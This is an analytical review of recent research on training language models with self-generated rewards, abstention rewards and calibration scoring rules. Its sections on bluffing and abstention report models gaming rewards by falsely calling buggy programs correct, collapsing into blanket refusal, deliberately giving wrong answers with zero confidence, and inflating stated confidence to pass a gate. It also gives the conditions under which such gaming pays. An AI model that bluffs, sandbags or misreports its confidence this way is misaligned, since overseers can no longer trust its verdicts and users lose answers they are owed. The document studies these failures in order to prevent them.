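Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Six samples give the same wrong answer, three give the right one, and one gives a different wrong answer. Majority vote rewards the six and not the three, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong and the noise is 0.9. If each sample instead earns its answer's share of the votes (0.6, 0.3 or 0.1), the noise falls to 0.58. Both methods skew towards rewarding errors. Coupling is at its maximum because the reward depends only on the model's own samples.

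To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic problems and corrupted the true rewards in controlled ways. More noise lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Coupling amplified updates in whichever direction the majority pointed.

Another experiment started from majority-vote rewards and used the true answers to correct some of them. Final accuracy was 57.6% with no corrections. Removing the reward from 10% of the wrongly rewarded answers raised it to 66.6%, and removing it from 30%, 50% and all of them raised it to 75.4%, 83.1% and 96.0%. Rewarding every right answer that the vote had left unrewarded raised it to only 74.8%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a wrong majority always contains more answers than the right minority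 it outvotes. Even so, the result suggests that keeping the 120 confident errors in the filtering example does more harm than losing the 120 hesitant right answers.

Their remedy, RLER, normally trains two copies of the model on different parts of the question set. The copies pool their votes, and each answer's reward is

(1 − α) × its share of the votes + α × (1 if it is the most common answer, otherwise 0),

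where α is the copies' combined confidence in the most common answer. When they disagree, α is low and less common answers still earn some credit. RLER also uses fewer samples of the most common answer for training when α is low. After training, it merges the copies into a single model.

Tan and colleagues tested RLER with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of competition problems. Average accuracy was 25.7% before training, 33.0% with majority vote, 35.3% with the best rival method, 37.5% with RLER and 38.9% with true answers. Their headline figures of a 6.2% improvement on the best rival and a 3.6% gap to true answers are relative. The absolute differences are 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points.

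This accuracy came with a narrower range of answers. The share of problems for which at least one of eight samples was right fell from 54.8% to 52.8% with RLER, and to 47.1% with majority vote. On the arithmetic problems, the best RLER run reached 71.5%, far below the 93.2% reached with true answers. Pooling votes can't remove mistakes that the copies of the model share, and copies that start from the same weights probably share many. In the competition experiment, when the pooled vote was wrong, the noise among the selected answers was still about 50%, compared with 65.5% without the selection step.

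### Confident examples in a prompt

A model can also reuse its confident answers as examples in its prompt, without any training. *Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry*, also from ICML 2026, tested this with two models that read images, Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B, over four rounds of geometry problems with diagrams. In one version, each model carried forward the examples it was most confident in, and in the other, those it had got right. The choice made no measurable difference to accuracy, calibration, abstention or confidence in wrong answers.

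*Cheap When Confident* describes the same experiment and reports that it used 40 multiple-choice questions. If the two versions differed on ten of them, a 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 15 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter. Pixtral also gave 63% of its answers the same top confidence, which left little basis for choosing the most confident ones. A comparison in *MILES* (2026), a method that gives GPT-4.1-mini a memory of earlier solutions, had a similar result. Building the memory from all confident examples worked about as well as using only the correct ones.

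There are good reasons not to expect the same from fine-tuning. A developer can remove a wrong example by changing the prompt, but a wrong training target changes the weights that produce the next round's answers. The model may also use prompt examples mainly as a guide to the format and style of a solution, which a wrong answer can show nearly as well as a right one, whereas fine-tuning explicitly raises the probability of the wrong answer.

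### Which remedies help?

Mixing in labelled data has the most direct support. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 500 labelled images, a random batch of 100 contained about one of them. Ensuring at least 16 per batch cut the error rate from 52.4% to 35.1%. Arazo and colleagues also tried mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels so that the network trains on less certain targets. Mixup alone gave 32.1%, and the two together gave 13.7%. Raising the minimum to 64 labelled images per batch increased the error rate to 19.4%. For language models, *TraPO* (2025) reports that true labels for 10% of the data brought reinforcement learning close to the results of full supervision.

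Labelled data can still disturb calibration. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half the model's answers with reference answers, its confidence ended 19 percentage points too low. They corrected most of this without labels by choosing a temperature that returned the model's average entropy to its starting level, when the model was calibrated. Calibration error fell from 0.192 to 0.074.

Keeping some low-confidence answers addresses the problem of selective labels, but only if the developer finds out whether those answers are right. Otherwise, it only adds data that is 70% wrong. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that reweighting can correct the bias if the researcher has a record of everything that influenced the decisions. A gate can meet this condition because its decision depends on a score the system can log, whereas loan officers act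 on unrecorded impressions. But a hard threshold gives low-scoring answers no chance of passing, and reweighting can't make up for answers that are never kept.

The gate therefore needs to pass some low-confidence answers at random, as *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) argues for decisions in general. If it passes 5% of the answers below the threshold, each one that passes counts 20 times in training. This weighting removes the bias on average but makes the results erratic. In the example, about 20 of the 400 withheld answers would pass, and about six of those would be right. One more or one fewer right answer would change the estimated total of right answers by 20. The random sample can also be used to audit the gate.

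The third remedy changes the fine-tuning loss so that the model gains less from becoming more certain. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) show why this may be necessary even when every training answer is right. They trained Llama 3 8B to answer MATH problems without showing its reasoning. Between the first and fourth passes through the data, accuracy with one sample per problem rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but the share of problems with at least one right answer in 256 samples fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. Late in the first pass, training on the easiest problems was already lowering that share. A confidence filter tends to keep easy problems, so it may well make the decline worse.

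Their alternative loss is

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N),

where p is the probability of the training answer. It rewards the model for producing the answer at least once in N samples. With N = 8, an answer with a probability of 10% pushes the weights about 67% as hard as under the ordinary loss, and one with a probability of 50% only 3% as hard. In a test with worked solutions and N = 64, the loss raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 samples from 60.9% to 64.3%, but lowered single-sample accuracy from 9.9% to 7.8%. The loss can't tell confident errors from confident right answers, so on data from a strict gate it would mute most of the lessons along with the mistakes.

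Sumit and colleagues compared several such losses in their five-round experiment. One ignores tokens to which the model already gives a probability above 90%, and another adds a bonus for entropy. Both kept confidence close to its calibrated level, but neither clearly improved the ranking of answers. The focal loss, which gives less weight to confident predictions, raised AUROC to 0.742, compared with 0.704 for ordinary self-training, but it left confidence 13 percentage points too low. The label-free temperature mostly corrected this. None of the losses made the model noticeably more accurate.

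Labels can correct the model's errors. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, correcting even a tenth of the wrongly rewarded answers clearly helped, so a developer with a small labelling budget should probably spend most of it on answers that pass the gate.

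## When does a reward for abstaining teach bluffing or blanket refusal?

A developer with an answer key can also train the model to do the gating itself by assigning a reward to "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that a penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. But training may not produce the policy that earns the highest reward. Bottman and Oblomkov found that modest changes in the payoffs can determine whether a model stays honest or almost always gives the reply that nobody checks.

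### Paying for a claim without checking it

The leading example is a model that reviews computer programs. It can call a program buggy and give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm this. It can also call the program correct, which no test can confirm, because tests can miss bugs. The model therefore gets a fixed reward b for every verdict of "correct", even when it bluffs by calling a buggy program correct. For a verdict of "buggy", it gets r if the input exposes a bug and nothing if it doesn't.

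Let p be the model's success rate, the share of its attempts that pass the check. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. In a GRPO group that contains both, training therefore favours the honest attempt when

pr/b > 1

and the bluff when pr/b is below 1. If p is 0.7 and both verdicts pay 1, training favours bluffing even though the model can expose most of the bugs. The payment for a working input would have to exceed 1.43 to reverse this.

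Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before reinforcement learning and tested the rule in seven conditions, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Two conditions used code, one used abstention, and four used logic puzzles in which the model must say whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. In the puzzles, "derivable" earned a reward even without a valid proof, while "underivable" earned r only with a valid certificate, a list of everything that does follow. No run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which they define as giving 20% or fewer honest verdicts. In six conditions, they found a ratio at which every run collapsed and another at which none did. The range between these ratios included 1 in four conditions and lay slightly below 1 in the other two. Some ranges are wide, such as 0.95 to 2.0 for both code models, and most endpoints come from a single run.

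### Why other training items shift the threshold

The training data also contain correct programs, and training on them makes the model more likely to say "correct". Because the same weights handle every program, some of that effect carries over to the buggy ones. On the easier puzzles, nearly all of the effect carried over. An update on a derivable puzzle moved the verdict on underivable ones about as far as an update on another underivable puzzle did.

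At first, an honest attempt must earn enough reward to overcome this extra push as well. Honesty rises at a given step roughly when pr/b > 1 + κ, where κ is the push from the other items relative to the push from the items on which the model might bluff. The exact condition gives more weight to success on items where the model's verdict still varies. For both code models, the threshold started at about 2.1 instead of 1. κ shrinks as the model masters the correct programs, because groups with equal rewards cause no update.

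Runs with pr/b just above 1 can therefore get much worse before they improve. At pr/b = 1.25, one code model went from flagging 66% of buggy programs to 0% by step 30, and recovered only to 39% by step 100. With correct programs removed from training, the same model flagged 92% of buggy programs after ten steps, but after 30 steps it was also calling every correct program buggy.

Raising the reward for the honest verdict had a similar side effect. At pr/b = 3, the share of correct programs that the models called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. At a ratio of 2, it hardly changed. The reward for reporting bugs can therefore be too high as well as too low.

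### The race between bluffing and improvement

Bottman and Oblomkov compared the check with a lottery to find out whether the check matters beyond the average reward it gives. The lottery gave a reward of r for an honest verdict with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, whether or not the certificate was valid. Both rewards had the same expected value at the start, but only under the check could the model get more reward by improving its attempts.

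The two rewards produced different results just below the threshold. Four runs were trained under each reward at pr/b = 0.95, on puzzles with two levels of reasoning. All four checked runs became less honest and then recovered, ending with 68–85% honest verdicts, while all four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. In the checked runs, the success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which took pr/b past 1.

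Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. While pr/b is below 1, bluffs replace honest attempts, but the remaining honest attempts still teach the model to write better certificates. Honest attempts recover if pr/b passes 1 before they disappear. At a pr/b of 0.93, one of two checked runs recovered within 100 steps, and at 0.80 none did.

Before running the experiment, they also simulated the race and recorded the predictions for harder puzzles with three levels of reasoning. The simulation gave each checked run at 0.92 a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three recovered, although they ended with 20–47% honest verdicts, compared with 0.2% or less under the lottery. Three runs are a weak test of a probability, but the simulation also correctly predicted that checked runs would stay ahead of lottery runs, which was a more demanding prediction.

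The race suggests a "generous, then cut" training schedule. The developer first trains at a high ratio with the check in place, then lowers the ratio once the model's success rate has improved enough to keep pr/b above 1. On the easier puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then cut it to 0.95, calculated with the original success rate. Honest verdicts stayed between 89% and 99% for the next 100 steps. In runs trained at 0.95 from the start, honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

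On the harder puzzles, the generous phase, which rewarded only valid certificates, raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. At a payoff equivalent to 0.92 for the original model, the improved model ended with 78–82% honest verdicts in three runs, while the original ended with 20–47%. The schedule helped here, but the researchers tested it from only one generously trained model at each level of difficulty.

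### Abstention on school mathematics

The same analysis applies to "I don't know", which also earns its payment without a check. Here the failure is needless silence instead of a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three payoffs doesn't affect their version of GRPO, which uses only differences from the group's average. Abstaining then pays b = λ and a right answer pays r = 1 + λ, so pr/b equals 1 when

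λ = p/(1 − p).

Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. Applying Chow's rule to this average accuracy puts the threshold at a penalty of 2.34. Training ran for 100 steps at four penalties, followed by a test on 500 other problems.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Multiple of 2.34 | Runs | Share of problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
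| 0.59 | 0.25 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 2 | at least 99% in both |

At the two lowest penalties, the model learned almost nothing about when to abstain, because it had abstained on only 2% of the problems before training. It still answered most of the problems where its chance of being right was too low to justify an answer. At the highest penalty, it abstained on every problem it had solved in all eight samples before training.

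The run at 2.93 started with accuracy slightly below the required 75%, but it kept answering. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, much as in the puzzle runs where accuracy passed the threshold before the model stopped answering. At 9.38, the model needed to be right 90% of the time and reached only 77% and 80% before it stopped answering. The run at 2.93 also produced the only visible sign of a working gate. The model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the others. But it still answered most of the problems it had often got wrong.

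### Why a penalty on hard questions silences easy ones

Suppose a model always solves 700 of 1,000 problems and always fails the other 300. With a penalty of 9.38 points per wrong answer, the best policy answers only the 700 and scores 700 points. Answering everything scores 700 − 2,814 = −2,114, and answering nothing scores 0. If the model can't yet tell the two kinds of problem apart, any change in its willingness to answer affects both, and the larger losses from wrong answers push it toward abstaining on both. It may stop answering before it learns the difference. Once all eight samples in a group abstain, the model learns nothing from that problem, however easy it is.

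*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument mathematically. It proves that if each question had its own adjustable probability of being answered, training with a weak KL penalty would approach Chow's rule. The collapse arises because questions share parameters and because answering everything loses points on average, which happens exactly when the penalty for a wrong answer is above p/(1 − p).

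They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions, some that it usually got right and others that it usually got wrong. The model's first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing. On 500 separate questions from the easier group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

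A control experiment removed the reward signal from the harder questions and left everything else unchanged. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. This is strong evidence that penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. The setting favours collapse into blanket refusal, though, because answering every question in the chosen mixture would lose points.

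A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering questions within ten training steps. After more than 6,000 steps it began answering again, and eventually did so selectively. But this was a single run, and most developers would have stopped it long before then.

A KL penalty that pulls the model toward its starting point can still fail to prevent the collapse. If a is the probability of answering, the gradients of both the reward and the penalty contain the factor a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001, so both gradients shrink as the model stops answering. The total penalty for never answering is also limited. For a model that starts by answering 88% of the time, never answering has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.05, a high setting, the penalty is about 0.11 points per question. Che and colleagues show that measuring the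 divergence in the opposite direction would keep the model from abstaining on every question, because that penalty grows without limit as a approaches zero.

Standard GRPO adds another problem because it divides each score by the group's standard deviation, a step that Bottman and Oblomkov left out. Suppose seven of eight samples abstain and the other is wrong. After the division, the wrong answer's score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 9 or 1. The size of the penalty therefore has no effect on questions that the model rarely answers, and the threshold becomes 50% whatever the developer intended. Training would then push the model to answer a question that it has a 70% chance of getting right, even if the penalty was meant to require 90%.

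### Fixed three-way rewards in larger models

TruthRL, the best-known method of this kind, gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with several others by training two models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from web searches.

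| Model and reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Fixed three-way reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
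| KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

The fixed three-way reward removed most of the errors, but Qwen also lost about half of its right answers. In another Llama run, with smaller batches, abstention rose to 100% and learning stopped. One would expect this from Bottman and Oblomkov's condition, because before training Llama was right on 41% of the questions it answered and Qwen on 34%, so answering everything lost points for both. The condition fits only approximately because Gao and colleagues used the standard form of GRPO. They trace the problem to early training, when most of the groups of samples that could teach the model about abstention contained only abstentions and wrong answers, so abstaining scored above average.

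KARL's reward depends on whether any sample in the group is right. If at least one is, a right answer earns +1, and both abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If none is, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so that accuracy can rise before abstention takes over. In the second, all of them use KARL's reward. This resembles "generous, then cut", but follows a fixed schedule instead of a measured success rate. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage could not restore abstention because there were no abstentions left to reward.

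KARL kept more right answers than the fixed reward, but it also left more wrong ones (nearly five times as many for Qwen). This may be partly because its reward often encourages guessing. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one right answer, and in those groups abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer.

Fixed rewards sometimes work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstention gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and errors, across several models and datasets. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's published successes came from training data on which answering earned more reward on average than abstaining, for instance because the model could use retrieved documents. A developer can check this before training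 by measuring the model's accuracy p on the training questions and comparing p/(1 − p) with the planned penalty.

### Does the reward need to depend on difficulty?

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed reward for abstaining wrongly treats all questions as equally difficult. It proposes a reward of 1 − 2p̂ for abstaining, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in a group of samples that were correct. This reward is +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded. Putting this term directly into the reward changed the group's average and weakened the signal from correct answers on hard questions, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. TIAR therefore scores the samples with the fixed three-way reward first, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the scores of those that abstained.

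Pan and colleagues' formula, which rewards abstaining with 1 − 2p̂ instead of a fixed 0, changes less than they suggest. Attempting an answer earns 2p̂ − 1 on average, so under either reward, abstaining is the better choice when p̂ is below 0.5. The formula strengthens the incentive to answer very easy questions and abstain on very hard ones, but it doesn't move the threshold. It also can't help once every sample in a group abstains, because p̂ is then undefined.

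The experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that includes many unanswerable questions. Abstention was measured by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. Llama trained with TIAR had a higher F1 than Llama trained with the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about as many as chance would produce. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% with the fixed reward.

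The results don't establish that TIAR is better than the fixed reward. The paper describes TIAR as the best method in five of six categories, but in its main table, which has one dataset per category, TIAR leads outright in only one category with Llama and two with Qwen. Each result comes from a single run, and the variation between runs may be larger than the gains. Accuracy on all six datasets was also lower with the adjustment at 30% strength than at full strength or with no adjustment, by at least 17 percentage points on one dataset, and the theory gives no reason to expect this.

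### An objective that resists silence

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how narrow the useful range of a fixed reward for abstaining can be. In a maze, a small network could try to reach a goal for a reward of 1 or walk to a nearby safe square for a reward of c. With c = 0.1, it stopped using the safe square. With c = 0.2, it still reached the goal some of the time but soon stopped improving. At 0.3 and above, it went to the safe square every time. Qwen3-1.7B-Base also learned to abstain on all its math training problems when abstaining earned 0.4.

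Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward for each question with

(1 − c) · log P(right) + c · log(1 − P(wrong)).

The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers become rare, so training keeps pushing the model to find them. In practice, the algorithm divides the weight of each right answer by the number of right answers in its group, so a single success among many abstentions has a large effect on the update.

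The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five values of c, each paired with an instruction about how cautious to be. On recent AIME problems, changing from the least cautious instruction to the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by 3.1 percentage points. The model was right at most 20.9% of the time under the least cautious instruction, so it lost at least a seventh of its right answers, but that is a small loss for removing nearly nine tenths of the errors. In Minesweeper, a version trained with c = 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a version trained without credit for playing safe. A version trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method and the same c won no games.

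GracefulRL discourages a model from always abstaining, but it also encourages some guessing. If the model's answers have a fixed probability q of being right, the objective is highest when the model always answers for q ≥ c and answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q) for q < c. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the model should answer 40% of the time, even though never answering would maximize the average reward. Training with a limited number of samples makes the model more cautious than this on very hard questions, because a group of samples without any right answers only trains it to avoid errors.

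All the language models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the tasks were short questions or puzzles that a program or another model could grade. Cursor's Tab model is some evidence that a three-way reward can also work in a large product, but its penalty for rejected suggestions was so low that always showing a suggestion may never have been a losing strategy.

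## Can a scoring rule keep stated confidence honest?

A reward for abstaining fixes one confidence threshold in advance, and the model only chooses whether to answer. A developer who wants to set the threshold later, or use several, needs a graded signal. One way to get it is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence as a number, then reward it based on both. The reward formula matters because some formulas that favour honest numbers also favour wrong answers.

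### The RLCR reward

The best-known formula comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The first term is the usual reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 2q − q², and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

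p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

On the right-hand side, any gap between q and p lowers the average reward by the square of the gap, so the best report is the true probability. This makes the rule a proper scoring rule. An honest report earns p² on average, which grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

In the earlier example, answer A is right on 40% of the questions and answer B on 35%. Giving A and stating 40% confidence scores 0.16 on average, while giving B and stating 35% scores 0.12. Giving A and stating 100% scores 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20.

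The same formula follows from Chow's rule. Suppose a quiz with a threshold t gives 2(1 − t) points for a right answer, deducts 2t for a wrong one and gives zero for abstaining, so that answering raises the expected score only if p is above t. A model that states a confidence of q in effect answers at every threshold below q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that developers can also weight the thresholds unevenly, for example to emphasise strict gates, without giving the model an incentive to misreport its confidence.

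### Why the logarithmic score can reward wrong answers

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It adds ln q to the reward when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. Combined with the reward for correctness, an honest report earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average. An answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is surely wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. A model in doubt would do better to write nonsense and disown it than to offer its best guess. An honest attempt only pays more than nonsense when p is above about 65%.

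Damani and colleagues show that a large enough reward for correctness can make any bounded scoring rule safe, but no finite reward is enough for an unbounded rule such as the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit. Tan and colleagues give a condition that is easy to check in a proper scheme: when stated confidence is almost zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just meets this condition, since both earn 0. Doubling the weight of the squared error would break it, because an honest report of confidence p would then earn p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right.

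Damani and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then could either predict the next draw or output −1 with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it learned to output −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. When trained with the squared error, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

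The game's prompt made the failure more likely by offering −1 as a way out. When they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, a set of ordinary questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and they saw no sign of deliberate errors. Tan and colleagues do report that models deliberately get some questions wrong on practical datasets under schemes that fail their conditions. The risk is clearest when there is no reward for correctness. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and rewarded only its calibration, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Applying the reward only to the part of the reply after the answer prevented this collapse and kept accuracy at 62.0%, but the AUROC of the stated confidence was just 0.53.

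### What RLCR changed

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, using GRPO with 32 samples per question and no KL penalty. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the training data included questions the model could not reliably answer. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence. They compared RLCR with training for correctness alone, which raises confidence regardless of accuracy. For the correctness-only model, they also measured two other signals, the token probability of the answer and the output of a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict errors.

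| Signal | HotpotQA, AUROC | HotpotQA, ECE | Six other tasks, AUROC | Six other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

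RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for correctness-only training. This difference of nine questions in 1,000 could easily be chance. On the other tasks, RLCR was slightly more accurate (56.2% versus 53.9%).

The fall in calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 overstates what a gate would gain there. The token probabilities of the correctness-only model ranked HotpotQA answers a little better than RLCR's stated confidence did, so a developer with labelled questions and access to those probabilities could have set a suitable threshold without new training. RLCR's advantage in ranking appeared on the other tasks, where labels for resetting a threshold are most likely to be missing. Even there, a calibration error of 0.21 means that the developer can't treat stated confidence as the probability that an answer is correct.

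In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.26 with correctness-only training to 0.10 with RLCR, at almost the same accuracy (72.9% and 72.7%). The separate classifier matched RLCR on calibration and beat it on ranking, with an AUROC of 0.78 to RLCR's 0.67. RLCR caught up after a short round of fine-tuning on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. But that version was less accurate on other tasks, at 43.8% compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often reasoned to the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

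The reward improved calibration more than the analysis did. Telling the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's. A developer who wants shorter replies (113 tokens on average instead of 249) could leave the analysis out.

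Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, arrived at the same reward: 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. On factual questions, training cut calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and raised accuracy slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Much of this came from a general drop in confidence. Judging from their figures, average confidence fell from about 87% to about 40%, so a gate at 70% would probably have passed far fewer answers, right or wrong.

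### Does the penalty cost accuracy?

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found a larger downside in an independent test. Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six problem sets, including recent competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
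| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Some of these sets are small, so a two-point gap may be noise, but Llama's seven-point drop is hard to explain that way. However, the AUROC of Llama's stated confidence rose from 0.51 to 0.80, which could be a good trade for a product that withholds doubtful answers.

The formula suggests one reason for the loss. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%, compared with 1 under a plain correctness reward. An honest model states low confidence on hard problems, so its rare successes there have little influence on training. The optimal policy is the same, but the model may learn more slowly on the hardest problems. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the loss, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would offset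 part of the effect.

Lee and Lee propose a remedy, RL-ARC, in which the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward falls with the squared difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning when it is wrong. Accuracy recovered to 56.5% for Qwen2.5 and 56.7% for Llama, and calibration error was lower than with RLCR for all three models. The new reward isn't a proper scoring rule. If both extra penalties had the same weight as the original one, a model with a 70% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating about 58% confidence in its answer. This pull towards understatement may still be useful, because the models started out badly overconfident.

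Tan and colleagues show how to get some of that pull while keeping honesty the best policy for the model. All proper scoring rules give the highest expected reward for stating the true probability, but some penalize overstatement and understatement by different amounts. One such rule gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. At a true probability of 70%, overstating by 20 points lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and understating by 20 points lowers it by 0.05, whereas RLCR's rule lowers it by 0.04 in either case. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. A developer who worries more about confident errors than lost coverage has reason to prefer a rule that penalizes overstatement more.

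### How a gate can break the incentive

All of these results assume that nothing else in the reward depends on the stated confidence. A gate can easily break this assumption. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer who wants fewer escalations adds a bonus B to the RLCR reward whenever the stated confidence reaches the threshold t.

A model with a true probability p below t has two sensible options. An honest report earns p². Reporting exactly t earns

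p² − (t − p)² + B,

so exaggerating is better when (t − p)² is less than B, or

p > t − √B.

With a threshold of 0.8 and a bonus B of 0.04, the square root of B is 0.2, so the model maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.8 for every answer with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. At p = 0.65, an honest report scores 0.4225 on average, while reporting 0.8 scores 0.44. At p = 0.55, the honest report still scores higher, with 0.3025 compared to 0.28.

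If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 and the model reports them honestly, the gate passes half of the answers, and 10% of those are wrong. With the bonus, it passes all of them, and 20% are wrong. Even a small bonus has a large effect because the width of the affected band is the square root of the bonus. A bonus of 0.01 affects a band 10 percentage points wide. To keep the band to 2 points, the developer would have to limit the bonus to 0.0004.

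Unlike the logarithmic score, the bonus doesn't encourage wrong answers, because a better answer still earns more at any stated confidence. It distorts only the stated confidence, so the damage is easy to miss in a chart of accuracy. Many answers would have a stated confidence of exactly 0.8, but this might not look suspicious because language models often state round numbers anyway. Raising the threshold slightly would separate out the exaggerated answers again, but only until the next round of training used the new threshold.

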